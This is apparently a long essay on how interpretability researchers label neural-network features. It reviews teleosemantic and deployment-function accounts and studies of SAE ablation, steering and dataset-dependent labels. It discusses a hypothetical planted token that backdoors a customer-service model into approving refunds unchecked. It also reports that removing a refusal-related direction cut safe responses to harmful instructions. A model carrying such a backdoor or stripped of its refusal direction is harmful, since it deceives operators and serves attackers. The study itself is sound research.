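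One existing experiment comes close to testing this. Researchers pushed two models' activations away from a city's true coordinates, and the models became much worse at naming the city's country. But the researchers scored the answers for truth, although both models had learned only to predict text, and they did not try the rival shift towards word statistics. The result shows that the models used the information about location, but not what the features had the function of tracking.

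The history view also has a strange consequence, which Coelho Mollo and Millière accept. Suppose an untrained network's random starting weights happen to be identical to those of a fully trained network. The two networks would respond identically to every input and every ablation, yet the untrained network's features would represent nothing, because no training selected them. Similarly, suppose a network trained only to predict text happens to end up with the same weights as one also trained on human preferences. The first network would lack any content that the second gets from preference training.

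Many researchers study models whose training records they cannot see. If training history sets a feature's function, these researchers can measure everything the feature does and still be unable to tell whether its label is correct.

### Words, beliefs or the world

*Do LLMs Really Represent the World?*, a 2026 ICML paper, accepts teleosemantics for the sake of argument and reaches a different conclusion. It argues that the features of a model trained only to predict text represent statistics about which words occur together, and that fine-tuning redirects them towards the beliefs people express in texts and in their judgements of the model's answers.

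The Polish example shows why one might think so, because the reward follows what the judges believe. Judges who have not heard that the capital has moved will prefer "Warsaw", judges who have heard a false rumour of a move will prefer "Kraków", and training will reward whichever answer they prefer. Cojocariu (2026), in *How Do We Ground 'Grounding'*, raises the related objection that teleosemantics owes its credibility to organisms that evolved to feed and flee, whereas a language model's history of selection is connected to the world through human raters. Mallory, in *Teleosemantics for neural word embeddings*, applies a version of the theory to an algorithm that turns words into lists of numbers, and concludes that the lists describe facts about the contexts in which the words appear.

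Coelho Mollo and Millière can reasonably reply that the judges' beliefs are usually true on the subjects they judge, so training may select for tracking truth by way of belief, as evolution selected for tracking low oxygen by way of magnetism. This reply is weakest where the judges share a mistake. Training then consistently rewards the falsehood, and a feature that survives because of those rewards can't have survived by tracking the truth. Whether training selects for truth may therefore differ from one subject to another within the same model.

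A feature's function also depends on the kind of training. Some robots use models that learned to turn images and instructions into movements and were rewarded for movements that achieved a physical goal. If the reward depends on whether the robot has picked up a cup, training can connect a feature to the cup itself without relying on anyone's beliefs about it.

The dispute matters little for a label like "refund request", because people who judge customer-service replies can nearly always recognise a refund request. It matters more for "deception". If training selected a feature for tracking what judges regard as deception, a lie that would fool the judges falls outside the feature's content. The feature would be inactive during such a lie, and this would not be an error. *Do LLMs Really Represent the World?* ends with the milder conclusion that a model might understand things about the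 world without having representations directed at it.

### Functions that come from use

Williams has since argued that accounts of what AI systems represent should not appeal to history. He presents the alternative in *Doing without etiological functions in AI metasemantics*, a talk on the programme of ESPP (2026), a conference on philosophy and psychology. An etiological function comes from a thing's history, and metasemantics is the study of what gives things their meaning. Williams points out that networks are artefacts, so the intentions of the people who make and use them may matter more than they do for frogs.

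His account has two steps:

1. A system has the deployment function of doing X if people design, deploy or use it to do X.
2. A component has the deployment function of doing F if it contributes to the system's deployment function by doing F.

A chatbot that people use to answer factual questions has the function of answering them, even if its training only rewarded predicting text. So "Warsaw" is a wrong answer after the move to Kraków.

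The second step faces an objection from the philosopher Clint Hurshman. Engineers do not design the inner parts of a neural network and have no beliefs about what most of them do, so it is hard to see how their intentions could give those parts functions. Williams replies with the example of Roman concrete, which is unusually durable in seawater because it contains minerals that form tiny plates and resist fracture. The Romans could not have conceived of these plates, but they wanted concrete that would last in the sea. Williams holds that the minerals therefore had the function of forming the plates. In the same way, a feature can have the function of carrying information about refund requests even though nobody at the company knows the feature exists.

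Williams sets three requirements for an account of functions in AI systems. It must allow components to malfunction, allow features to misrepresent, and suit the purposes for which researchers describe features as representing things. He thinks an account based on history meets only the first two. Interpretability researchers want to predict failures, fix harmful behaviour and build models that serve people better, and for these purposes success means doing well at the tasks people now use the model for.

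The first requirement separates deployment functions from a weaker notion that goes back to the philosopher Robert Cummins, on which a part's function is its contribution to whichever capacity of the whole system someone is analysing. Someone might analyse how a heart contributes to circulation, or how it contributes to the sounds in a stethoscope, but neither analysis implies that the heart is supposed to do anything. On this account, a heart that stops pumping has lost one causal role and may have gained another, but it has not failed. Some supporters of such accounts define malfunction as statistically abnormal functioning. Applied to features, that definition amounts to the typical-role view and has the same difficulty with common errors.

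Deployment functions may not fully avoid the difficulty. If a component gets its function by contributing to the system's purpose, it has to make that contribution at least sometimes, or it would have no function to fail at on other occasions. The definition does not specify how often is enough, so a feature that helped in one context out of a million and did harm in the rest would be a hard case. A defender could count only contributions large enough to explain why the system succeeds, which would handle the beavers' false alarms but leave some borderline cases.

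The third requirement is also open to dispute, because history helps to predict failures. Coelho Mollo and Millière cite evidence that the statistics of a model's training text strongly shape its behaviour on other tasks. For example, someone who knows that writers mention Australia and Sydney together can guess that a model might wrongly name Sydney as Australia's capital. A defender of deployment functions can accept all this, because history may explain why the model gives the wrong answer even if the users' purpose makes that answer wrong.

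Deployment functions can't explain where meaning originally comes from, because they depend on people's intentions, which already have content. This matters to Coelho Mollo and Millière, who want to show that a network's states can have meaning without an interpreter, but much less to someone who only wants correct labels. Unlike the wiring view, the account can explain how a feature can mean one thing in a copy of a model that answers customers and another in an identical copy that helps a novelist, since the two groups of users need different information from the feature.

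### A response to a rare token

The two versions disagree most clearly about rare behaviour. Suppose that in the toy customer-service network the unit u, which becomes active only when the rare token raises h, makes the model approve the refund without checking the order. Whether this is a function then depends on what training rewarded and on what the shops that use the model want:

| | Shops want these approvals | Shops do not want them |
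|---|---|---|
| Training rewarded them | History: function. Deployment: function. | History: function. Deployment: malfunction. |
| Training did not reward them | History: by-product. Deployment: function. | History: by-product. Deployment: malfunction. |

The top right-hand case could arise if someone slipped in a few training examples where the token leads to approval. On the history view, the token's rarity doesn't matter, because those examples explain why the network contains u, just as the few real predators explain why beavers dive. So u has the proper function of responding to the token, and it works correctly when it does.

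On the deployment view, the approval is a malfunction of the model as a whole, because the shops use the model to handle refunds according to their rules. Unit h has carried out part of its job, since there really is a refund request. Unit u contributes to nothing the shops want, so it seems to have no deployment function that it could fail to perform. By the same reasoning, it represents nothing. Yet an analyst trying to explain the approvals needs a label for u more than for any other unit. The deployment view doesn't supply one, but the analyst can get one from the history view or, more simply, from u's causal role in Cummins's sense.

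Which verdict a researcher needs depends on the decision. The researcher needs to know what the shops want to decide whether the approvals have to stop, and knowing the training history helps in deciding how to stop them. If training rewarded the approvals, training the model again on the same data will probably bring them back, even after someone has removed u. A new training run from a different starting point will probably not reproduce them if they were an accident of the starting weights. The researcher needs the wiring or an intervention to find out which inputs cause the approvals, and neither the training history nor the intended use will help much with that. A report on u should state separately what it does, whether training rewarded it and who wants it, because a single word like "malfunction" would hide these differences.

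The claim that training selected u for producing approvals requires evidence that the approvals improved the model's results during training and that u helped produce them. Finding the token in the training data is not enough. With saved copies of the model from different stages of training, a researcher could ablate u in each and check whether results on the training examples get worse. Without such copies, the claim remains a hypothesis.

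### When purposes conflict

Williams's definition covers people who design, deploy or use a system without ranking them, and their purposes can conflict. The company that built the model may want it to follow a general policy, a shop may want to talk customers out of refunds, and the customers want their money back. If a polite reply makes customers give up, h serves the shop's purpose and frustrates the customers', so the same reply succeeds relative to one deployment function and fails relative to another.

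A conflict between purposes need not affect a feature's label. The shop and the customer disagree about what should happen after a refund request, but both need the model to recognise one. h serves both purposes by carrying the same information, so both support the label "refund request". Their conflict would affect the label only if they needed different information from h, as the customers and the novelist do. One could then say whose purpose the label assumes. But if a user switches from making a complaint to writing a story mid-conversation, the feature's content may change between messages.

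The person who planted the token is a harder case, because they also helped to design the model, in a sense, and wanted it to approve refunds when the token appears. If this purpose counts, u has a deployment function and can represent the token, but the approvals are no longer simply a malfunction. If only legitimate purposes count, the approvals are a malfunction, but u again has no label. Which purposes are legitimate depends on who has authority over the model, which we can't settle by studying its features.

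The history view faces a similar conflict, because text prediction may have selected a feature for one effect and later training for another. Biologists meet the same problem in penguins, whose flippers descend from limbs that evolved for flight. On "modern history" theories, recent selection determines the function, so flippers are not for flying. In a network, the last stage of training that helped to keep a feature as it is would take priority, so fine-tuning could change what the feature means. But a short final stage may leave most features almost unchanged, and the earlier stages still explain why those features exist. Two features in the same model could therefore get their functions from different stages, and an analyst would have to examine each feature separately.

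## Whether a feature has the same effect in every context

A feature can have a typical role only if it does roughly the same thing in most contexts. The toy unit h meets this condition, because removing it makes the reply less polite wherever it is active. A real feature might change the output in unrelated ways in different contexts. It would then have no typical role for a label to describe. The combined view would have the same problem, since it also takes a feature's meaning from its typical role. The history view would also be hard to apply, because it is hard to say what training selected a feature for if the feature has no consistent effect.

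Hoang, Chatterjee and colleagues (2026) ran the most direct test, in *Sparse Autoencoders Encode Both Concepts and Functions*. Using a method they call Feature-Effect Geometry Analysis, they removed the same SAE latent from the language model Gemma-2-2B in many contexts and compared the resulting changes in the logits.

### Removing the same feature many times

For each context c in which latent j is active, the SAE rewrites the model's activations after layer 12 as a sum of latents. The researchers run the rest of the model twice, once from this sum and once from the same sum with latent j set to zero. The effect of removing the latent is the difference:

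Δⱼ(c) = logits without j − logits with j

This is a list with one number for each token in the vocabulary. A negative number means the latent was supporting that token. Both runs start from the SAE's version of the activations, so the difference between them does not include the SAE's reconstruction error.

Setting latent j to zero always subtracts a multiple of its direction dⱼ. If the effects on the logits point in different directions across contexts, the later layers must have produced the difference by combining the subtraction with information from the rest of the text.

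To measure how well the effects agree, the researchers divide each one by its length, which leaves only its direction, and average the cosine similarity over all pairs of contexts:

C = average of cos(Δⱼ(a), Δⱼ(b)) over all pairs of different contexts a and b

C is 1 if all the effects point the same way, about 0 if they are unrelated, and negative if they tend to oppose each other. To count as having one direction, a latent needs a C of at least 0.80. Suppose that the vocabulary contains only the words "apple", "car" and "lamp", and that a researcher removes two latents in three contexts each:

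| Latent | Context 1 | Context 2 | Context 3 | C |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Always supports "apple" | (−2, 0, 0) | (−4, 0, 0) | (−3, −1, 0) | 0.97 |
| Supports the word to be copied | (−3, 0, 0) | (0, −3, 0) | (0, 0, −3) | 0 |

The cosines for the first latent are 1, 0.95 and 0.95. For the second they are all 0, because no two of its effects involve the same word.

The score depends on the choice of contexts. If the word to copy were "apple" in 90% of the second latent's contexts and a different word in each of the others, C would be about 0.9², or 0.81. The latent would pass the test, and a researcher might label it "apple".

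A feature can also score high despite having a second effect in only some contexts. In the toy network, with politeness and u as the two outputs, removing h changes them by (−1, 0) in an ordinary context and by (−4, −2) in the rare one. The cosine between these changes is 0.89, so h passes for any mix of the two contexts, although removing it affects u only in the rare one. Hoang and colleagues flag latents whose effects vary greatly in size, but h would stay below their threshold.

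### Features for facts and features for operations

The researchers compared two groups of latents, value-like and pointer-like. The names come from programming, where a variable can hold a value or a pointer to the place where a value is stored. A value-like latent is tied to information that stays the same across contexts, such as a fact about Paris. A pointer-like latent is tied to an operation, such as copying, that applies to whatever the text supplies.

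A search procedure chose the value-like latents using sentences such as "The city of Paris is located in the country of". It looked for the smallest set of latents that could change the answer without changing other facts. Patching in these latents' activity from the same sentence about Tokyo should make the model answer "Japan", but its answers about the language and continent of Paris should stay the same.

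The pointer-like latents came from four tasks in which the answer depends on the prompt:

- In sequence copying, a string of random words appears twice, and the model has to give the word that followed it the first time.
- In Word Content, the prompt assigns a label to each of several pairs of words. The model has to spot one of the pairs among unrelated words and give its label.
- In a reasoning task, the prompt gives rules about made-up categories, such as "Every storpist is a stopin", and the model has to complete one.
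- In a translation task, the prompt gives some translated words and asks for another. Hoang and colleagues treat this task as mixed, because the model also needs to know the vocabulary.

To qualify for a task, a latent had to be active at the last token of at least 90% of the prompts. It also had to be active on at least 90% of the prompts in at least 90% of the groups that shared a template or a set of examples. The rule favours latents that are active regardless of the answer. No latent that qualified for any of the four tasks was in the value-like set from the same SAE.

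A latent can be active during a task without contributing to it, so the researchers also ablated the selected latents together. In one type of SAE, ablating the nine latents selected for Word Content reduced accuracy from 100% to 18.4%. (Accuracy started at 100% because the test used only prompts that the model had answered correctly.) Ablating nine control latents with similar frequency and strength left accuracy at 93.6%, on average over 20 random draws. For every task and every SAE, ablating the selected latents reduced accuracy more than ablating the controls, but sometimes only slightly. For sequence copying in another SAE, accuracy was 95.7% after ablating the selected latents and 98.3% after ablating the controls.

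As a group, the nine latents clearly matter for Word Content, but the experiment does not show that each one matters or that they matter only for this task. Four of the five latents that qualified for sequence copying are among these nine, so some of the nine may serve a more general function, such as finding the answer in the prompt.

The researchers used three types of SAE, which differ in how they keep most latents at zero. The table shows how many latents had each pattern of effects, leaving out value-like latents with too little evidence to analyse:

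| Group | Latents | One direction | A few directions | Diffuse | Undefined | Other |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pointer-like, all SAEs | 239 | 3 | 3 | 74 | 159 | 0 |
| Value-like, ReLU | 7,715 | 5 | 1,078 | 1,860 | 4,760 | 12 |
| Value-like, TopK | 1,167 | 14 | 424 | 277 | 441 | 11 |
| Value-like, Matryoshka Batch TopK | 1,750 | 6 | 530 | 452 | 759 | 3 |

There were 239 pointer-like cases, counting a latent once for each task it qualified for. Of these, 80 fell into a defined category: 74 were "diffuse", meaning that their effects spread over many directions, and 3 had effects along one direction. The other 159 were "undefined", meaning that they fitted no category. Every case was tested for a single direction first, and the undefined cases failed that test, so the share of pointer-like cases with one direction is 3 in 239.

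About 19% of the value-like latents, which are tied to facts, had effects that stayed within a few directions, compared with about 1% of the pointer-like latents. Effects that stayed within a single direction were rare in both groups. Only 25 of the 10,632 value-like latents (0.2%) and three of the pointer-like latents (1.3%) had them. Three latents are too few to establish a difference between the groups, but being tied to a fact evidently does not give a latent a fixed effect on the output. Hoang and colleagues suggest that removing a latent for France might make "Japan" more likely in one sentence and shift the model towards Spanish in another.

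Some of the value-like latents may also have little to do with countries. In the ReLU SAE, the search selected 12,900 of about 65,500 latents, before the researchers dropped those with too little evidence. That is about a fifth of the SAE, and it seems unlikely that so many latents represent which country a city is in.

The study covers one small model, one layer and mostly artificial prompts, with at most 64 contexts for each latent. More than half of the latents in both groups were classified as undefined. The researchers also measured effects only on the final logits, so a latent with a consistent effect on the next layer could look diffuse after a dozen more layers. The results are strong evidence that few latents in the middle of this model push the output in one fixed direction. It is unknown how many would do so in a larger model or in ordinary text.

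### One role, many words

A feature can have the same role in every context even if its effect has no fixed direction. Suppose a latent helps the model repeat earlier text. It makes "apple" more likely in one text and "car" more likely in another, so removing it changes different words each time and C is close to zero. But someone who knows the latent's role and has read the text can predict which word will become less likely. Low agreement between effects therefore shows that the latent doesn't always promote the same words, but it may still do the same job each time.

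There is evidence that a single vector can trigger an operation that gives different answers for different inputs. *Function Vectors in Large Language Models* (2023) extracted vectors from tasks and tested whether they worked only by making likely answers more probable. It compared them with substitute vectors that raised the probability of the same words by the same amounts. The substitutes did not recover the originals' full performance, though in some cases they recovered part of it when they included enough words. The paper concludes that the original vectors are references to functions.

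A network can also reuse one operation in several tasks. *a geometric calculator*, a case study by the interpretability company Goodfire, describes how Llama 3.1 8B works out which month comes six months after August. The model converts August to 8, adds 6 to get 14, and converts the result to February. It seems to use the same "addition module" for other tasks with a similar structure. Ablating this module would lower the logits of months in one task and of other words in another.

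Ablating the nine Word Content latents subtracts multiples of nine fixed vectors, and it made the model fail on most prompts. Hoang and colleagues suggest that fixed vectors may not be enough to control operations like copying, but their results do not establish this. The same intervention inside the network can have different effects on the output because the later layers apply it to different text.

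Any feature can be said to have a fixed role if the role is allowed to be complicated enough, because any set of effects fits a rule like "does this in context 1, that in context 2". Causal abstraction has the same problem when it allows any translation between the network and the higher-level model. The rule therefore has to be short, and researchers have to state it before testing it on new contexts.

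For copying, such a test is easy to design. Let t(c) be the word that copying would produce in context c. A researcher removes the latent and calculates

g(c) = average change in the logits of the other words − change in the logit of t(c)

If the latent supports copying, g(c) should be positive in nearly every context that calls for copying. Suppose the three contexts in the three-word example call for copying "apple", "car" and "lamp" in turn. The copying latent has a C of 0, but its g is 3 in all three contexts. The latent that always supports "apple" has a C of 0.97, but its g is 2, −2 and −2. The two measures rank the latents in opposite orders because they test different claims.

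A fixed copying role would be less likely if g(c) were positive about half the time and negative the rest, with no short rule to predict which. It would also be less likely if the latent still supported "apple" after a researcher changed the earlier word from "apple" to "car". If removing the latent did as much damage to tasks that involve no copying as to tasks that do, it might have a fixed role, but "copying" would be too narrow a label. A value of g(c) near zero is weaker evidence against a copying role, because other parts of a network sometimes compensate for an ablation.

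Hoang and colleagues compare a latent's effects with each other rather than with the right answer, so their analysis does not measure how often g(c) is positive. The ablations show that groups of latents support the tasks, and the geometry shows that single latents rarely have fixed outputs, but neither result shows whether single latents have fixed roles.

Fourteen of the value-like latents in the table had effects that lay along one line but pointed in opposite directions in different contexts, so each latent supported certain words in some contexts and suppressed the same words in others. Although it involves few latents, this is the hardest result in the table to reconcile with fixed roles. Such a latent could still have a single role. For example, it might mark the country under discussion, while the sentence determines whether the model should name that country or a different one. But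 a defender of fixed roles would have to find a rule of this kind for each latent and show that it predicts the direction of the effect in new contexts.

A feature's role may also be stable only within one kind of prompt. *Causality ≠ Invariance* (2026) builds one set of vectors from the activity of the attention heads with the largest causal effect on the answer, and another from the heads whose activity best tracks the concept the question is about. In Llama 3.1 70B, the first set grouped by the format of the question, with an average cosine similarity of 0.90 between vectors for the same format. The second set grouped by concept. So the heads that most affect an answer may not be the ones whose activity stays the same when the format of the question changes.

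Even if the same task produces different vectors in different formats, those vectors could still have the same role, since later layers could treat them in the same way. Patching can help test this. If a vector from one format makes the model perform the task in another, its role covers both formats. If it works only in its own format, a label that omits the format is too broad.

### Input features and output features

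Looking for a feature's effect on the logits makes more sense for some features than for others. In the two Gemma 2 models that Arad and colleagues studied, early layers contained mostly "input features", which reflect the tokens that activate them, and late layers contained mostly "output features", which promote particular tokens. Most features in the middle layers had low input and output scores.

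Hoang and colleagues studied a layer about halfway through the smaller of these models. Few latents there are output features, so fixed effects on the output should be rare. If latents in that layer mostly pass information to later features, the natural way to test their roles is to measure whether they consistently affect those features.

Output features seem to have more consistent effects. Arad and colleagues calculate a latent's output score from its effect after a single opening, "In my experience,". The score still predicted which latents would work when the researchers steered them after 50 openings, which would be unlikely if effects varied freely between contexts. The average number of a latent's favoured tokens that the model used per text was 0.5 to 0.6 across all latents, and 1.1 to 1.4 across those with an output score of at least 0.9. The score also helped among late layers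 alone, so it does more than separate latents in early layers from those in late layers.

This supports a fixed output direction only for a minority of latents, since even a threshold of 0.01 excluded about 60% of the latents. The experiments also used strong steering, which may override differences between contexts that would matter at natural strengths.

The few latents that scored high on both measures behaved oddly when steered. One is active on "contact", and its direction most strongly promotes forms of that word, but steering it made the model write "lenses" repeatedly. The model seems to have continued as if "contact" had just appeared, much as steering the "primary" latent produced "school". Such a latent may always signal that a certain word is present, while its effect on the output depends on what usually follows that word.

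Every feature that matters has both an input role and an output role, so the division between input and output features does not refute the typical-role view. An input feature's output role may just be to activate later features, which is hard to put into words. Still, the division makes some labels misleading. "Refund request, makes replies polite" describes both roles of the toy unit h. In a real model, one early latent might detect the request and several late ones might produce the polite wording, so the label would describe a chain of features rather than any one of them.

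The same division appears when researchers choose latents with a probe. *Decodability is Not Causality* (2026) reports that removing a probe's whole direction from a model changed its behaviour on 18.1% of statements. Removing the 16 latents that best matched the probe's direction changed the behaviour on 6.8% of statements, compared with 12.1% for 16 latents that both matched the direction and strongly influenced the output, and 0.7% for 16 random latents. Knowing which features carry some information is therefore a useful but incomplete guide to which features the model uses. *Enhancing SAE-based Steering via Neighbor Integrated Feature Selection* (2026) similarly concludes that the latents whose activity correlates best with a behaviour are often not the best ones to steer.

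### Steering effects that vary with the prompt

Researchers who steer models usually add the same vector for every prompt. In a common method, contrastive activation addition, the vector is the average activation on examples that show a behaviour minus the average on examples that don't. *Understanding Unreliability of Steering Vectors in Language Models* (Braun, 2026) tests this method on 36 sets of questions about a model's behaviour and personality. Steering usually worked on average, but the size of the effect varied from prompt to prompt, and on some prompts steering made the intended behaviour less likely.

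*Probabilistic Concept-Aware Steering for Trustworthy LLM Inference* (2026) reports that about a quarter of prompts resisted steering at standard strengths. A much higher strength worked on nearly all of these prompts, but the model's answers often became incoherent or drifted off topic.

A steering vector can have different effects in different prompts even if each feature that makes up the targeted behaviour has a stable role. The vector is an average that a researcher has constructed, and the network may not use it as a unit. Braun found that steering is more reliable when the differences between paired examples point in similar directions. If they point in different directions, their average may represent none of them well. Braun concludes that a straight line is often too simple an approximation of how the model represents the behaviour.

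Some of the reversals seen with ordinary steering vectors may come from a small component of the vector that has little to do with the intended behaviour. In *The Sharp Directions Are Against You*, Azizi, Fayyazi and colleagues (2026) looked for directions in which a slight change to the vector causes a large change in the model's behaviour. Removing these "sharp" directions from a steering vector hardly altered it (its cosine similarity to the original stayed above 0.974). Steering along the sharp directions pushed behaviour the wrong way on 53% to 100% of inputs, depending on the condition.

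SAE latents avoid some of these problems, because nobody has to average over examples of a behaviour to obtain them. Duan (2026), in *Pre-Intervention Prediction of Sparse Autoencoder Steering Side Effects*, steered 300 latents in each of four models. The contexts included some where the latent was strongly active, some chosen at random and some where it was barely active or inactive. Duan then compared the change in logits in each context with the average change for that latent, ignoring whether the two pointed the same way or in opposite ways. The table gives the averages for groups of latents on new contexts, together with the number of layers that came after the intervention:

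| Model | Layers remaining | Agreement with average effect |
|---|---|---|
| Pythia-70M | 1 | 0.80–0.88 |
| GPT-2 small | 4 | 0.54–0.61 |
| Gemma-2-2B | 13 | 0.17–0.21 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 15 | 0.21–0.22 |

Agreement was much lower in the two models with many layers remaining. Later layers could explain this if they turn the same steering into different outputs, but the models also differ in size and in their SAEs. Duan also used the same steering strength in all four models, although their typical activation sizes differ. In GPT-2, doubling or halving the strength left agreement at about 0.60. In Gemma, agreement fell to between 0.07 and 0.10 when opposite effects counted against it, so steering a latent sometimes pushed the logits in the opposite direction from its average effect.

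These figures are not directly comparable with Hoang and colleagues' results because Duan activated latents in contexts where they would normally be inactive. This tests how the rest of the network can respond to a signal more than what the latent usually does. Both studies still found that effects on the output vary a great deal in the middle of Gemma-2-2B.

Some of the variation is predictable. Duan could predict which latents would have steadier effects in Pythia and GPT-2, but not in Gemma or Llama. In GPT-2, latents whose directions lay close to those of many other latents had less steady effects. Similarly, *Look Before You Steer* (2026) reports that the layout of nearby directions partly predicts how strongly a researcher has to steer a latent to get a fixed effect.

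A feature's effect can also change with the strength of steering, as with h, which activates u only above a certain level. Riegler and Torpmann-Hagen (2026), in *Steering grids for sparse-autoencoder features*, studied a Gemma latent labeled "AI self-disclaimer", which is active on phrases such as "as an AI". Without steering, 97.2% of the model's answers to three personal questions contained a disclaimer, and 5.6% used a collective "we". When they steered against the latent by about a quarter of the activations' usual length, disclaimers fell to 61.1% and every answer used "we". The text was about as varied as normal and mostly free of repetition, so the change was not just a breakdown in the model's output.

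Someone reading the label "AI self-disclaimer" would expect fewer disclaimers but not the new voice. It is unclear how common such switches are. In Qwen3-1.7B, a similar latent replaced disclaimers with a contemplative voice, but only 12 of 96 answers were free of heavy repetition. A search through 50 Qwen latents found no other coherent switch. Riegler and Torpmann-Hagen attribute this result to the model's tendency to break down at the strengths where its style changes, so the search is weak evidence about other models.

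The same experiments show that a feature's effect can depend on which other features are available. Pushing down any one of three Qwen latents did not disrupt recipes or instructions for changing a tyre. Pushing down all three together kept the structure of the text but filled it with meaningless codes in 7 of 72 answers. Five other sets of three latents, matched for the overall size of the push, produced this pattern in none of 360 answers, although they did other damage.

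Newer methods adapt steering to the prompt. *IDEEA* (2026) describes using one direction for every input as a central limitation of standard steering, and proposes choosing the direction by matching the input's activations to clusters of earlier examples. *Steer Like the LLM* (2026) examines how a model's internal state changes when the prompt itself asks for a behaviour. When a prompt encouraged flattery, the strength of the change varied considerably from token to token. Steering with constant strength therefore differs from what the model does when it follows an instruction.

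Such methods could help distinguish a feature whose role changes from one whose role is fixed but depends on the text. If a short rule for when and how strongly to steer keeps working on new prompts, the rule is a good candidate for part of the feature's role. If every new kind of prompt needs its own correction, the feature may not have a single role that a label could describe.

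## Which contexts count as typical

Nearly all the contexts in which the toy unit h is active are plain refund requests, but this depends on the text the model receives. If fraudsters learned the rare token and put it into half of all refund requests, h would be 4 as often as it is 1. A feature's typical role depends on which contexts are sampled, so two researchers who sample different text can give the same feature different labels without either making a mistake.

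### One neuron in several datasets

The best-known case involves BERT, an early language model that turns sentences into lists of numbers. In *An Interpretability Illusion for BERT*, Bolukbasi, Pearce and colleagues (2021) looked for the sentences that most strongly activate neuron 221 in its last layer. They searched several datasets, each of which alone would have suggested a clear label for the neuron. The top sentences from the website Quora were questions about what a song means. Those from Wikipedia began with a date and described an event. Those from novels described characters pulling things such as a business card or a walkie-talkie out of a pocket or coat.

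The researchers used 624,712 sentences from four datasets, one from Quora, two from Wikipedia and one from novels. They showed annotators ten sentences at a time without revealing whether they had chosen the sentences using a neuron, using a random direction in activation space, or at random.

| What picked the ten sentences | Sets of ten | Sets in which both annotators saw a pattern |
|---|---|---|
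| A neuron | 25 | 80% |
| A random direction | 33 | 82% |
| Chance | 29 | 14% |

Across the four datasets, a neuron had 2.5 distinct patterns on average. Random directions produced patterns as often as neurons did, so a clear pattern among the top sentences is weak evidence that the model uses that direction. Bolukbasi and colleagues attribute this to BERT placing similar sentences close together, so that the ones furthest along any direction tend to come from the same cluster. The four datasets also occupy largely separate regions, and the furthest cluster differs between them.

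Some patterns did carry over between datasets. The researchers sorted sentences into fifths by a neuron's activity and checked whether a given word became steadily more or less common from one fifth to the next. Within a single dataset, 23% to 30% of neuron–word pairs showed such a trend, compared with 1.7% expected by chance. In all four datasets, 1.9% of pairs did. That figure would be about 0.5% if the datasets had nothing in common, so a few trends hold generally and most are specific to one or two datasets.

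The labels would disagree even if sentences were sampled from every activation level, not just the highest, because nearly every sentence in the Quora data that activates the feature would still be a question.

### Latents and the text behind their labels

Researchers hoped that SAE latents would have more stable meanings than neurons. *Building Fast, Evaluating Slow* (2026) tests this by labelling and scoring the same latents on four bodies of text, from the Pile, a large mixed collection that resembles the training data, to code from GitHub. It also varies the examples, the model that writes the labels and the wording of the labels, and concludes that choices like these dominate the variation in scores. A lower score on code doesn't prove that a latent means something else there, though, because the label may only be less precise.

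Kantamneni, Engels and colleagues (2025) give a clearer case in *Are Sparse Autoencoders Useful?* They used a latent in Gemma-2-9B, automatically labelled "mentions of living rooms", to detect sentences that contain the phrase "living room". They measured the chance that the latent is more active on a random sentence with the phrase than on one without it, which would be 0.5 for a useless latent. It was 0.99 for English sentences and 0.64 for their French translations. The latent was not active on the French phrase, and it was less active on every other translation they tried than on the English. Its label is accurate for a sample of English text, but a company with French customers would need a narrower one, such as "the English phrase 'living room'".

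A feature can also be inactive in contexts where its label suggests it should be active. Tian, Tian and Hu (2025), in *Measuring Sparse Autoencoder Feature Sensitivity*, gave a language model 15 texts that activate a latent and asked it to write ten more like them. Of 1,347 latents in Gemma 2 2B whose labels had scored at least 0.9, 82 were active on half of the new texts or fewer, and 23 on a fifth or fewer. Poor imitation did not explain the failures, since people who compared 62 of them with the original examples judged 79% indistinguishable, against 83% for texts that did activate the latent. So a "harmful request" latent might respond to only some harmful requests, and examining only the texts that activate it would not reveal this.

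The problem seems to be worse for abstract concepts. *Do Sparse Autoencoders Generalize?* (Heindrich, Torr and colleagues, 2025) describes a search in Gemma 2 for latents that indicate whether the model has enough information to answer a question. On the standard reading-comprehension questions used for the search, the best latents were right about 80% of the time. Several of those latents also worked on equations with missing values, and a few worked on questions about celebrities, but they did badly on a set of yes-or-no questions. The search had missed other latents, in an earlier layer, that worked well on the yes-or-no questions, the equations and the celebrity questions. A label such as "unanswerable question" would have been accurate for the first dataset but misleading for the rest.

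The choice of training text also affects which latents there are to label. *SAEs are highly dataset dependent* compares two SAEs for the small chat model Qwen 1.5 0.5B Chat, one trained on the Pile and the other on a million chatbot conversations. Earlier work had found a direction that controls whether a chat model refuses harmful requests. A single latent from the chat SAE reconstructed that direction at least as well as 32 latents from the Pile SAE. The chat latent was active at the end of harmful requests, whereas the closest Pile latent responded to mentions of harm in general, such as the word "bomb". This is probably because the Pile contains plenty of text about harm but few instructions to help cause it, so an SAE with a limited number of latents gains little by giving such instructions their own latent.

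Even with the same SAE, a latent can activate in different contexts after the model changes. In *Feature Drift*, Galichin, Korznikov and colleagues (2026) applied SAEs for six base models to the chat versions of those models. For both the base and chat versions of Gemma-2-2B, they listed the 64 latents most associated with harmful rather than harmless instructions, and only five latents were on both lists. Removing a direction built from the chat model's list cut the share of safe responses to harmful instructions from 100% to about 10%, while removing one built from the base model's list cut it only to about 70%. Some of the difference may come from the format of the prompts, since the base model had no chat template. Labels based on ordinary text in the base model would not reflect the change, whether the weights or the format caused it.

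### When meaning shifts within a conversation

A sample of separate texts can miss changes that happen within a single text. In *Linear representations in language models can change dramatically over a conversation*, Lampinen, Li and colleagues (2026) studied a direction in Gemma 3 27B that separates true answers from false ones. They gave the model questions such as whether sound can travel through a vacuum, each followed by "Yes" or "No", and trained a classifier to predict from the activations at that word whether the answer was true. Most researchers would label this direction "factual".

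The researchers then told the model that it was opposite day and added two questions with reversed answers. After that, false answers to new questions lay on the "factual" side of the direction and true answers on the other. Perhaps the direction had only tracked which answer the model was supposed to give. To rule this out, they trained a new classifier that included opposite-day prompts, so it had to follow the truth even where the expected answer was false.

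The new direction also flipped, though only for some questions. The researchers replayed one conversation in which the model discusses its own consciousness, and another in which it praises the spiritual power of chakras and eventually calls itself a god. The direction still separated true from false answers to general science questions. For questions on the topic of the conversation, true answers ended up on the false side. The model's own answers changed in a similar way:

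| Questions | Correct with no earlier conversation | Correct after the consciousness conversation | Correct after the chakra conversation |
|---|---|---|---|
| General facts | 99.0% | 95.0% | 95.0% |
| Consciousness | 86.4% | 36.4% | – |
| Chakras | 77.8% | – | 0% |

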